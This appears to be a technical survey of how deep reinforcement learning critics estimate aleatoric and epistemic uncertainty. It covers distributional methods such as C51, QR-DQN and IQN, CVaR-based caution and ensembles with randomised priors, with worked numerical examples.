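# Estimating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning agents

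## What a critic predicts and the two reasons it can be uncertain

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a road. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks produce the agent's behaviour. Many of these agents also have a critic, a network that predicts how much reward the agent will go on to collect. The critic usually outputs a single number, with no indication of how reliable it is. Research on uncertainty in these agents tries to estimate that reliability and to separate two reasons for doubt. The outcome may depend on chance, which is called *aleatoric* uncertainty, or the agent may have had too little experience to predict it well, which is called *epistemic* uncertainty.

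### From rewards to Q-values

The standard description of the problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent picks an action $a$. The environment then pays a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, $\pi$. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on:

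$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return.

The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. It obeys the Bellman equation, which ties the value of one step to the value of the next:

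$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

A critic could learn Q-values by waiting for each episode to end and adding up the rewards. Most algorithms instead use the Bellman equation, which lets them learn after every step. The best-known example is the Deep Q-Network (DQN). *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) describes DQN as minimising the squared difference between the critic's estimate $f_\theta(s,a)$ and the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} f_{\theta'}(s',a')$. Here $f_{\theta'}$ is a frozen copy of the critic that the algorithm refreshes periodically.

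Suppose the critic rates an action at 8. The agent takes it, receives a reward of 1, and lands in a state whose best action the frozen copy rates at 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, so the error is 2, and a training step moves the 8 some way towards 10. This is called a bootstrapped target because only the reward of 1 came from the environment. The other nine points came from the critic's earlier estimate, and any error in that estimate carries over into the new one. Statisticians use "bootstrap" to mean training on random subsets of the data, for which "resampling" is the safer word. Charpentier and colleagues compare the critic's training to ordinary regression, with the important difference that the agent's exploration determines which targets the critic trains on.

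Actor-critic methods use two networks. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic, which also learns from bootstrapped targets, guides the actor's training. After training, a DQN agent still needs its critic, because it takes whichever action the critic rates highest. In soft actor-critic and similar methods for continuous control, the actor can act alone, so a deployment may leave the critic out. An uncertainty estimate requires keeping the critic and running it on the action the actor proposes. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C) normally train a critic that rates only states, $V(s)$. It can indicate uncertainty about a state but cannot compare two actions within it. (Charpentier and colleagues list PPO and A2C beside DQN as approximating the Q-value, which is a little loose.) Some agents have no critic, including many language models trained by reinforcement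 learning.

### One payoff, two parts of the variance

Charpentier and colleagues describe the two uncertainties as two layers of probability. The lower layer is a distribution over outcomes, with parameters $\theta$, and its spread is the aleatoric uncertainty. The upper layer is a distribution over $\theta$, because limited data leave many values of $\theta$ plausible, and its spread is the epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, repeat the example of a weather forecaster who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can give 20% as a best estimate while being unsure of it for lack of data. More data might well change the 20% estimate but would not change the 50% forecast.

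A single payoff is enough to put numbers on this. A step pays 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the agent does not know $p$. Its belief about $p$ is a Beta distribution, the usual choice for an unknown probability. Beta$(a,b)$ has mean $a/(a+b)$. Each payoff of 1 that the agent observes adds one to $a$, each 0 adds one to $b$, and the belief narrows as they grow. The law of total variance splits the variance of the next payoff $R$:

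$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}(p) = \frac{ab}{(a+b)(a+b+1)} + \frac{ab}{(a+b)^2(a+b+1)}$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ is the aleatoric part, the variance that would remain if $p$ were known, averaged over the agent's distribution over $p$. The term $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the epistemic part, which comes from the agent's uncertainty about $p$.

With a Beta(2,2) belief, the total uncertainty is 0.25, of which 0.20 is aleatoric and 0.05 is epistemic. If the agent then watches 36 more trials and half of them give a reward, its belief becomes Beta(20,20). The total is still 0.25, but the aleatoric part is now about 0.244 and the epistemic part about 0.006. An agent that reports only the total would give 0.25 both times, even though it knows far more about the step the second time.

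A critic predicts returns, which sum rewards over many steps, and the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the variance grow at different rates with the number of steps. Suppose the same unknown $p$ governs ten such payoffs, with no discounting. Lucky and unlucky draws partly cancel, so the aleatoric variance grows tenfold, to 2.0 under Beta(2,2). An error about $p$ shifts the expected payoff in the same direction at every step, so the epistemic variance grows a hundredfold, to 5.0. Epistemic variance is a fifth of the total for one payoff and about 70% for ten.

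A neural critic does not maintain a Beta distribution. Instead, a critic that predicts many quantiles of the return approximates the lower layer (aleatoric uncertainty), and an ensemble of separately trained critics approximates the upper layer (epistemic uncertainty).

### Random to whom?

Returns can be random for several reasons. The reward for the same action may vary, as it does on a slot machine. The transition may also vary, as when a gust of wind pushes a drone off course. The agent's own policy may be random, either because the agent is still exploring or by design, and then returns vary between runs even in a deterministic environment. Other drivers or players may make choices that the agent cannot predict. Part of the state may also be hidden. For example, the order of a deck is fixed once it has been shuffled, but the next card is still random to a player who cannot see it.

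A car hidden behind a building is uncertain in the same way as the cards. Suppose a car comes out on one approach in ten. After a thousand more approaches, the driver can estimate that rate more accurately but still can't tell whether a car is coming this time. This uncertainty depends on what the driver can observe. A camera on the corner would remove it, and memory might too. If the car was visible in a gap between two buildings three seconds earlier, a critic can use that information only if its input covers the last few seconds rather than just the current image.

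*JUCAL* (2026), which introduces a method for calibrating both uncertainties in classifiers, notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty because it changes the problem. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives an example in which classes of data points overlap when plotted on one feature but separate when a second is added. Adding the second feature lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the same points now leave much more of the space empty. Likewise, the driver's new camera produces many images that the critic was not trained on.

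The choice of network matters, just as the choice of sensor does. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, built a two-class problem with known true probabilities and trained networks of different widths on it, repeating every setting 100 times. Even with 20,000 training samples, predictions from networks with one or two units in each hidden layer were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. This excess disappeared in wider networks, but anyone who had only the small ones would have attributed it to noise in the data, because more data did not remove it.

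### The dispute over the two-way division

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) argue in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on risk and reliability analysis, that the type of an uncertainty depends on the person building the model. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. On this account the distinction is a useful convention, and two competent modellers may draw it differently.

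Machine learning researchers adopted the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" and often interpreted them more rigidly. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part of the total and aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part. Much of the later disagreement is about what "reducible" means.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that two concepts are too few. Researchers want to know how uncertain a model's predictions are, how much more data would change that uncertainty, how well the model predicts, and how dispersed the data are. Because they have only two terms for all of this, researchers have used "aleatoric" to mean the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, the uncertainty that would remain with infinite data, and the quantity a model currently computes as a stand-in for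 that remaining uncertainty.

The Beta example shows this last confusion. The 0.20 was the agent's estimate of the variance that data cannot remove. If $p$ is in fact 0.5, the true figure is 0.25, and the total will settle back at 0.25 however long the agent watches, although 0.05 of it looked reducible. If $p$ is 0.9, the true figure is 0.09, and the total eventually falls by 0.16. The split is correct on average over the agent's beliefs but can be very inaccurate in a particular case. Bickford Smith and colleagues found the same problem when the split uses entropy instead of variance. In very simple simulations with exact updating, the supposedly reducible part was a poor estimate of how much uncertainty went away, and it improved only as data accumulated.

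Their replacement starts from a decision and a chosen loss function, and defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action under current beliefs. This definition gives variance for squared error and entropy for logarithmic loss. The reducible part is the expected fall in uncertainty as new data come in, and it is well defined only once the learning method and the policy for gathering data are also fixed. This requirement is serious in reinforcement learning, because the agent's own behaviour gathers the data.

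*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves the point about data gathering. Its example has two regions and one hidden fair coin, tossed once. All the training data lie in region 0, where the labels are fresh coin flips that carry no information about the hidden coin. In region 1, the label equals the hidden coin. Measured as variance, the total uncertainty in region 1 is 0.25, and the aleatoric part is zero because anyone who knew how the hidden coin landed would predict the label perfectly. The uncertainty is therefore all epistemic, yet a million more samples from region 0 would not reduce it, while one sample from region 1 would remove it.

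The standard formula and the standard definition ("the part that more training data removes") therefore classify the same uncertainty differently. Young proposes three classes: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only a different source of data would remove. In the extreme case the training set contains nothing from region 1, but adding a few samples from there hardly helps. Young shows that when a small fraction $\eta$ of the samples come from region 1, $n$ samples do almost nothing to reduce the uncertainty until $n$ is of the order of $1/\eta$. An agent that normally reaches some kind of state once in 100,000 steps would therefore need of the order of 100,000 steps before its data reduced its uncertainty about that kind of state.

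Researchers also disagree about how to classify errors that come from an unsuitable model. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes one school that counts them as aleatoric, because no model in the chosen class can remove them, and another that does not, because a better class could. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, conclude that popular definitions directly contradict each other. The estimates also do not always behave as their labels suggest. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) cites results by Mucsányi and colleagues in which, for entropy-based splits, the "aleatoric" scores identified unfamiliar inputs better than the "epistemic" scores did.

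Sale and colleagues (2026), as reported by Alamri and colleagues, defend the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They hold that it is always relative to a stated setup, meaning which data, features and models are free to change, and that its alleged failures belong to particular mathematical frameworks. Alamri and colleagues accept that the terms have a meaning once the setup is explicit, but want anyone who calls uncertainty "reducible" to say which resource would reduce it. More computation can fit a model better, more data can constrain it further, and a richer class of models can remove errors that neither computation nor data can remove. The word "reducible" is also slightly misleading, because when an overconfident network trained on little data receives more, its uncertainty may go up while its predictions get better.

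The objections to the definitions seem right, but the papers that raise them reach a less drastic conclusion than their titles suggest. Bickford Smith and colleagues still divide uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts, and insist only on stating what the division depends on. Reliability engineers still use the old terms with the same caveat. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li et al., 2026) treats the wind on a building as random, but notes that the wind's statistics come from historical records, so the model of the randomness is itself based on limited knowledge.

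For a deployed agent, most of the dependence is harmless because its sensors and network are already fixed. But the source of its future data is still open, so Young's third class matters. A driving agent that has never entered a tunnel will learn little about tunnels from another year on open motorway. It still makes sense to call this ignorance epistemic, because somebody could collect the missing data.

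### Caution, or more data and help

It is useful to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately because an agent should respond to them differently. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a small grid with a cliff. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching the goal. The direct route runs along the ledge, where wind knocks the agent off with probability 5%, and has an average return of 4.8. A detour always returns 4. More training cannot remove the risk from the wind, so the choice of route depends on how much risk the agent is willing to accept. An agent that maximises its average return takes the ledge, while a cautious agent accepts 0.8 points less on average for a certain return. When Clements and colleagues subtracted a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty from each action's value,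 their agents learned to take the detour.

Early in training, the same agent has hardly tried the detour, so it cannot tell that the detour returns 4. It should try the detour rather than be cautious. Clements and colleagues therefore used epistemic uncertainty to drive exploration. An agent that mistook aleatoric uncertainty for epistemic uncertainty would explore regions that, as Charpentier and colleagues observe, may be uninformative (a very noisy sensor, for instance) or dangerous.

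After deployment, exploration may be too risky, so an agent that lacks experience needs another option, such as a simple fallback behaviour or asking a human operator. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that must decide immediately. The source does matter when the agent can wait or ask. An operator who knows a junction that is unfamiliar to the agent can explain how traffic moves there, but can't predict when the next gust of wind will come any better than the agent can.

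## Training a critic to predict the spread of returns

An ordinary critic outputs 5 both for an action that always returns 5 and for one that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. A distributional critic predicts how probable different returns are, so its outputs for these two actions differ. It also learns from bootstrapped targets, but each target is a distribution instead of a single number.

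### The Bellman equation without the average

Let $Z(s,a)$ be the random return that follows action $a$ in state $s$, so that its mean is the Q-value. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, start from a Bellman equation that leaves out the expectation:

$$Z(s,a) \stackrel{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma Z(S',A')$$

The $D$ means that the two sides have the same distribution. The randomness on the right-hand side comes from the reward, the next state and action, and the return from there on. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 and then leads, with equal probability, to a state where the return is always 10 or to one where it is always 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return from the action is either 10 or 1, with a mean of 5.5 and a variance of 20.25. A single transition shows only one of the two outcomes, so the critic has to learn the mixture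 from many transitions.

Bellemare and colleagues prove that repeated exact updates converge to the true distribution from any starting guess if the policy is fixed, but that this guarantee fails when the agent improves its policy as it learns. In their example, one action returns 0 and another returns $\epsilon + 1$ or $\epsilon - 1$ with equal probability, where $\epsilon$ is tiny, so the second action is slightly better on average. An error slightly larger than $\epsilon$ makes the critic prefer the first action. The predicted variance one step earlier then drops from 1 to 0, while the Q-value hardly changes. When a safe and a risky action are nearly tied, the predicted spread can therefore jump around during training even though the means converge.

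### Bins, quantiles or a bell curve

A network cannot output an arbitrary distribution, so the designer has to choose a form for it. C51, proposed by Bellemare and colleagues, fixes 51 possible returns in advance and learns a probability for each. For Atari games they used values from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. Rewards and discounting can move these values off the grid, so C51 projects their probabilities back onto it. For example, with a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a next-state value of 4 becomes 4.6, midway between the grid values 4.4 and 4.8, so each of them receives half of its probability. The critic then trains like a classifier, with the projected probabilities as its target. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code for the projection, with a separate case for updated values that land exactly on the grid, because both of the usual weights are then zero and the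 probability would otherwise be lost.

Fixed bins train reliably and can represent two separate outcomes, such as losing a life and surviving. But the designer must know the range of returns, because C51 counts anything above the top value as the top value. Projecting returns onto the bins also adds variance. If the return is always 4.6, splitting it between bins at 4.4 and 4.8 keeps the mean but creates a variance of 0.04, and every update can add as much again. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the total can reach about 2 in a task with no randomness. Bellemare and colleagues were surprised to see broad, nearly Gaussian distributions in deterministic Atari games, and suspected this discretisation.

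*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, which instead fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. Each of its $N$ outputs estimates one quantile, the value below which a given share of returns falls. With five outputs, the shares are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the midpoints of five equal slices of probability. QR-DQN doesn't need a projection step or a range of returns chosen in advance.

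The critic never observes a quantile directly, only individual returns or targets, so it needs a loss whose minimum is the wanted quantile. For a share $\tau$, an estimate $\theta$ and an observed return $z$, the quantile regression loss is

$$\rho_\tau(z - \theta) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(z-\theta) & \text{if } z \ge \theta \\ (1-\tau)\,(\theta - z) & \text{if } z < \theta \end{cases}$$

Suppose the possible returns are −10, 2, 4, 6 and 8, all equally likely, and one of the critic's outputs should learn the 0.3 quantile. An estimate that is too low adds 0.3 to the loss per unit of error, and one that is too high adds 0.7. Dabney and colleagues swap the two weights when they describe the loss in words, but their formula is right.

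| Estimate $\theta$ | Cost from returns below | Cost from returns above | Average over the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 | 0.3 × (2 + 4 + 6 + 8) = 6.0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 | 0.3 × (2 + 4 + 6) = 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 × (14 + 2) = 11.2 | 0.3 × (2 + 4) = 1.8 | 2.6 |

The minimum is at 2, which is the 0.3 quantile because 20% of the returns lie below it and 40% lie at or below it. For any distribution, raising $\theta$ slightly increases the loss by $1-\tau$ per unit for every return below $\theta$ and lowers it by $\tau$ per unit for every return above. If a share $F$ of the returns lies below $\theta$, the average loss changes at the rate $(1-\tau)F - \tau(1-F) = F - \tau$. The loss therefore falls while $F$ is less than $\tau$ and rises once $F$ is greater.

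In QR-DQN, the observed return $z$ is a bootstrapped target. The algorithm picks the next action with the highest mean, takes that action's $N$ outputs, multiplies each by $\gamma$ and adds the reward. It then compares every current output with every one of these targets. Dabney and colleagues tested a simpler version, for a fixed policy, on a small windy grid, and the learned distribution converged towards the true one, which they measured with 1,000 complete runs. This is good evidence that the loss works, though only for a fixed policy and a state that the agent visited in every episode.

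*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduces implicit quantile networks (IQN), which take the quantile level $\tau$ as an extra input. Training uses random values of $\tau$, so the user can afterwards request any quantile, not just those on a fixed grid. This makes it easy to focus on bad outcomes, but part of the network must run once for every quantile requested.

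The simplest form is a Gaussian head, which outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. For a target $y$, leaving out constants, its loss is

$$\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The first term penalises a variance that is larger than necessary, and the second penalises one that is too small for the errors. If the average squared error is 4, a variance of 1 gives a loss of 4.0, a variance of 4 gives 2.4 and a variance of 16 gives 3.0. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error, which includes any error caused by the network being too small. A Gaussian head takes little computation and is easy to add to an actor-critic method, but it can only represent a symmetric distribution with a single peak.

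### Variance and the worst outcomes

Suppose a trained quantile critic outputs −10, 2, 4, 6 and 8 for some action. Each output represents a fifth of the probability, so the mean is 2 and the variance is $(144 + 0 + 4 + 16 + 36)/5 = 40$. With C51, the same calculation weights each bin's value by its probability. A Gaussian head outputs the variance directly.

Variance counts good luck as well as bad. An action with possible returns of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 14 has the same mean and variance, but its worst outcome is much milder. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) looks only at the bad end. It is the mean of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes:

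$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim U(0,\alpha)}\left[Z_\tau\right]$$

Here $Z_\tau$ is the $\tau$ quantile. For the first action, CVaR is −10 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and $(-10+2)/2 = -4$ at $\alpha = 0.4$. For the second action, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is −4. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary mean. To estimate CVaR with IQN, the user draws $\tau$ between 0 and $\alpha$ and averages the outputs. If the critic predicts costs instead of rewards, the bad outcomes are at the upper end, so the calculation uses the highest quantiles.

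The form of the critic's output distribution matters more for CVaR than for the mean. A Gaussian head with the correct mean and variance for the first action gives a CVaR of about −6.9 at $\alpha = 0.2$, but the true value is −10. It also assigns 17% probability to returns above 8, which the action never produces.

A common modification of the quantile loss distorts these readings too. Dabney and colleagues smoothed the loss in the QR-DQN paper by squaring errors smaller than a threshold $\kappa$, and the median Atari score rose from 199% to 211% of the human baseline. For errors in that range, however, the loss is no longer minimized at a quantile, and the outputs move closer together. If $\kappa$ is large enough to cover every error, the five outputs for the first action settle at about −5.4, −0.5, 2.0, 3.8 and 5.8, and their variance is 15 instead of 40. The threshold should therefore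 be small compared with the spread of returns. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) used $\kappa = 10$ for a simulated truck that receives 10 for crossing an intersection and −10 for a collision, so its variances are probably too low.

### A risk-averse rule on a risk-neutral critic

Choosing actions with the highest CVaR can fail to make an agent cautious if the critic was trained only for an agent that maximises its average return. Hoel and colleagues show why with a two-state problem. The payoffs below are illustrative, but they reproduce the thresholds in the original.

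In state 1 the agent can leave and receive 0, or continue to state 2. In state 2 it can take a certain 1, or gamble on an even chance of −1 or 5. There is no discounting. The gamble has a mean of 2, so a risk-neutral agent continues and gambles. For $\alpha$ above 0.5, the gamble's CVaR is

$$\frac{0.5 \times (-1) + (\alpha - 0.5) \times 5}{\alpha} = 5 - \frac{3}{\alpha}$$

This is below 1 when $\alpha$ is less than 0.75, so a cautious agent with $\alpha = 0.55$ should continue to state 2 and take the certain 1.

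The critic, however, learned its distributions from an agent that gambles. For "continue" in state 1 it predicts −1 or 5, with a CVaR of about −0.45 at $\alpha = 0.55$. Leaving is worth 0, so the cautious rule selects it. The agent gives up a certain 1 to avoid a gamble it would have refused anyway, because the critic's prediction is accurate only for the old policy. The rule happens to act correctly when $\alpha$ is between 0.6 and 0.75, so a test at one level of caution is weak evidence of how the rule will act at another.

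Hoel and colleagues acknowledge that Bernhard and colleagues had used this procedure for a simulated driving agent and reported fewer collisions. So it can help in practice, but it is not guaranteed to. The remedy is to train a separate critic for each value of $\alpha$ and also use the cautious rule to choose the next action in the bootstrapped target. Dabney and colleagues trained IQN this way on six Atari games, but left open whether such training always converges. Caution clearly improved the average score in two games, but the stricter of their two cautious rules did somewhat worse in two others. They could not explain the gains but suggested that caution may keep the player alive longer.

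Hoel and colleagues prefer to set a limit on the predicted variance and switch to a fallback policy above it, because they can adjust the limit after training. But their objection also applies to this method. In state 1, the critic predicts a variance of 9 for "continue". A limit below 9 would trigger the fallback there, even if the fallback would have taken the certain 1 in state 2. The critic's predictions are based on the agent acting as it did in training, which is no longer the case once it switches to a fallback.

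### Distributional critics in 2025 and 2026

C51, QR-DQN and IQN became known for their Atari scores. The median score over 57 games rose from 79% of the human baseline for DQN to 178% for C51 and 218% for IQN. The agents in these comparisons still chose the action with the highest mean return, so the scores show that predicting a distribution helps training but do not measure how accurate the predicted spread is.

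Recent work still builds on these algorithms. *ES-C51* (2025) changes C51's target to mix the distributions of several possible next actions instead of using only the best one, which should soften the jumps that occur when two actions are nearly tied. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an IQN critic on costs and applies CVaR to the highest-cost outcomes, so that the agent limits its bad cases instead of its average cost. In finance, *FineFT* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier trading agent that combined QR-DQN with a risk-averse policy. FineFT's own agent trades leveraged cryptocurrency futures. It recognises unfamiliar market conditions using separate networks trained on the market data, rather than the spread of predicted returns.

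In robot control, distributional critics usually guide an actor. Distributional Soft Actor-Critic (DSAC) predicts quantiles of the return. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) instead uses a Gaussian head, and uses the predicted standard deviation $\sigma$ to counter overestimation. Actor-critic methods tend to overestimate values because the actor learns to favor actions that the critic has rated too highly. The usual remedy is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. Stochastic Actor-Critic (STAC) trains one critic and subtracts $\beta\sigma$ from its predicted mean, both in the critic's targets and in the actor's objective. Özalp compared it with DSAC and ordinary soft actor-critic on nine simulated tasks, most of them walking or running robots. STAC had the highest final score on four, DSAC on four and soft actor-critic on one. This is a respectable result for a single critic,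 but it depends heavily on $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.5 increased a hopping robot's score from 1,132 to 3,364 but reduced a lunar lander's from 266 to −78.

The $\sigma$ in STAC does not measure the spread of returns. Its target uses the predicted mean at the next state, where a full distributional critic uses the whole predicted distribution. The law of total variance gives the difference:

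$$\mathrm{Var}\big(Z(s,a)\big) = \mathrm{Var}\big(r + \gamma\,\mu(s',a')\big) + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}\big(Z(s',a')\big)\right]$$

If we ignore the caution term $\beta\sigma$, STAC learns the first term on the right, which is the noise of one step. The second term contains all the later randomness. Suppose a robot walks nine steps along a firm corridor and then crosses a plank that breaks half the time. The variance of the return is high from the start, but the one-step variance is zero until the robot steps onto the plank, so an alarm based on it would sound too late.

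Özalp chose one-step noise because it is what causes overestimation. STAC agents become more cautious as $\beta$ grows because each target already contains the penalties from later steps. In a simple navigation task, agents with a higher $\beta$ went around a danger zone instead of through it, although Özalp ran each setting only once. However, the penalties accumulate in the mean, so $\sigma$ does not measure distant risks.

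There is also some doubt about what $\sigma$ contains. The simulator for the hopping robot is not random, so the noise there must come from the agent. Özalp attributes much of it to the actor, which keeps changing during training and so makes the targets vary. He calls this aleatoric uncertainty, but the label is doubtful because this noise would fade if the actor stopped changing.

### Errors, rare disasters and unfamiliar states

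The same doubt applies to any critic with bootstrapped targets, because errors in predicted means can turn into predicted spread. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of two states that both have a return of exactly 5, but the critic currently predicts 3 for one and 7 for the other. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target for the action has a variance of 3.24, although the true variance is zero. More training would remove this spread, so it is epistemic error in an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Bootstrapping also passes the spurious variance back to earlier predictions, multiplying it by $\gamma^2$ at each step. Ten steps earlier, about 12% of it remains with $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 82% with $\gamma = 0.99$.

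Rare disasters cause the opposite error, a spread that is too small. Suppose an action returns 10 except for one time in 1,000, when a crash returns −1,000. Its mean return is 8.99 and its variance is about 1,019. QR-DQN used 200 outputs on Atari, and the lowest of them estimates the 0.25% quantile. The crash has a probability of only 0.1%, so a perfectly trained critic would output 10 for all 200 quantiles, giving a variance of zero and a mean that is too high. C51 could give the crash its correct probability, but with the return range used for Atari, it would record the crash's return as −10.

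Using more outputs, or choosing $\tau$ freely as IQN does, removes the grid's limit but does not supply the missing data. An agent that tries the action 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the crash. Even if it sees a few crashes, the CVaR for the worst 0.1% is estimated from only those few. A cautious agent avoids the risky action, so its critic gets even less data about it.

The spread is least reliable in states unlike those met in training. The loss doesn't determine the outputs there, so the gaps between the quantiles are partly accidental. Clements and colleagues prove that the variance of a single network's quantiles overestimates aleatoric uncertainty on average while the agent is still unsure of the quantiles themselves. They tested the effect in their cliff task with two cautious agents that differed only in how they estimated this uncertainty. The agent that used the raw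 variance overestimated the randomness, took longer to find the safe route and fell off the cliff more often during training.

A single network can extrapolate a narrow spread to a state outside its training data, even though its bias is upward and so errs towards caution on average. A critic trained only among slow cars may predict a safe crossing with high confidence when a fast car approaches. Its output alone is not enough to tell this case from a crossing that really is safe. Clements and colleagues remove the epistemic uncertainty from the measured spread by comparing the outputs of two networks.

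## Training an ensemble whose disagreement shows missing data

Clements and colleagues compare two networks, but most methods train a larger ensemble of separate critics. Zanger (2026), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls ensembles a de facto standard for estimating epistemic uncertainty in deep learning. Critics that start from different random weights end up giving nearly the same value to any action that the data cover well. Where data are missing, nothing in training forces them to agree, so their outputs depend on their starting weights and on how each one extrapolates. With $K$ critics, the disagreement is the standard deviation of their Q-values around the mean $\bar Q$:

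$$\sigma(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(Q_k(s,a) - \bar Q(s,a)\big)^2}$$

If five critics' estimates of an action's value are 4.9, 5, 5, 5 and 5.1, their disagreement, measured as the standard deviation, is about 0.06. If the estimates are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the mean is still 5 but the disagreement is about 2.8.

### Critics that agree without data

An ensemble whose networks differ only in their starting weights can fail to show where data is missing. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks on eleven points between −1 and 1, where the target was zero at every point except the rightmost. Networks that differed only in their starting weights fitted the points exactly and showed almost no disagreement, even far outside the data. Resampling, which trains each network on a different random subset,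 produced wide disagreement to the right because some subsets lacked the nonzero point. The networks still agreed to the left because every subset contained only zeros on that side.

This failure matters in reinforcement learning because rewards are often rare. If an agent has received only zero rewards, every critic can fit its data by predicting zero for all states, including those the agent has never visited. Resampling the data doesn't change this, because every resample also contains only zero rewards.

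### Random starts, resampled data and fixed random priors

Osband and colleagues therefore give each ensemble member a randomised prior, a second network with random weights that training never changes. Their full procedure for a DQN agent has five steps:

1. Start $K$ trainable networks $f_k$ from different random weights.
2. Pair each with its own fixed random network $p_k$, so that the member's output is $Q_k = f_k + \beta p_k$, where $\beta$ is the prior scale.
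3. For every transition the agent experiences, toss a coin for each member to decide whether the transition enters that member's data.
4. Train $f_k$ so that the sum $Q_k$ fits a bootstrapped target built from the same member's values at the next state.
5. At the start of each episode, pick one member at random and take the actions it rates highest until the episode ends.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and an action is worth 5 according to the data. If one member's prior outputs 2 for that action and another's outputs −1, training moves their trainable networks to 3 and 6, so both members output 5. For an unfamiliar action, the priors might output −1 and 3. If the trainable networks still output about 3 and 6, the members now output about 2 and 9. They disagree only because the priors changed between the two actions. If the priors had stayed at 2 and −1, both members would have output about 5 again.

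Priors and resampling contribute different parts of the disagreement. Osband and colleagues prove that a close relative of their procedure gives exact Bayesian answers for linear models with Gaussian noise. It adds random noise to the targets instead of resampling, and penalises large weights in the trainable part. The simplest case is estimating one unknown average reward from $n$ noisy rewards, with a noise variance and a prior variance of 1. The variance between members is then

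$$\frac{n}{(n+1)^2} + \frac{1}{(n+1)^2} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The first term comes from the noisy targets and the second from the priors. Before any data arrive, the variance is 1 and comes entirely from the priors. After nine rewards it is 0.10, of which 0.09 comes from the noise. An ensemble without priors would start with no disagreement, and one without noise would have a variance of 0.01 after nine rewards, a tenth of the correct figure. The guarantee that the variance is correct does not extend to neural networks, and Osband and colleagues present the linear result only as a sanity check.

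Step 5 helps the agent collect data. In one test problem, the agent drops one row per step through a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns, moving left or right each time. Each move right brings a small penalty, and the agent earns the reward of 1 only if it moves right every time. Random exploration needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes to find the reward, or about $10^{18}$ for the largest grid, which has 60 rows. A member that happens to overrate a distant, unvisited state can steer the agent there over many steps, which would not happen if a different member chose each move. With 20 members and priors, the learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. Resampled ensembles without priors did better than random exploration but failed on the large grids.

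In a second task, the ensemble with priors learned to swing up and balance a pole on a cart, while no other agent ever earned a positive score. Both experiments are strong evidence that disagreement guides exploration towards states the agent has not seen, but they do not test whether the size of the disagreement matches the critic's error. A deployed agent can skip step 5 and act on the average of the ensemble members.

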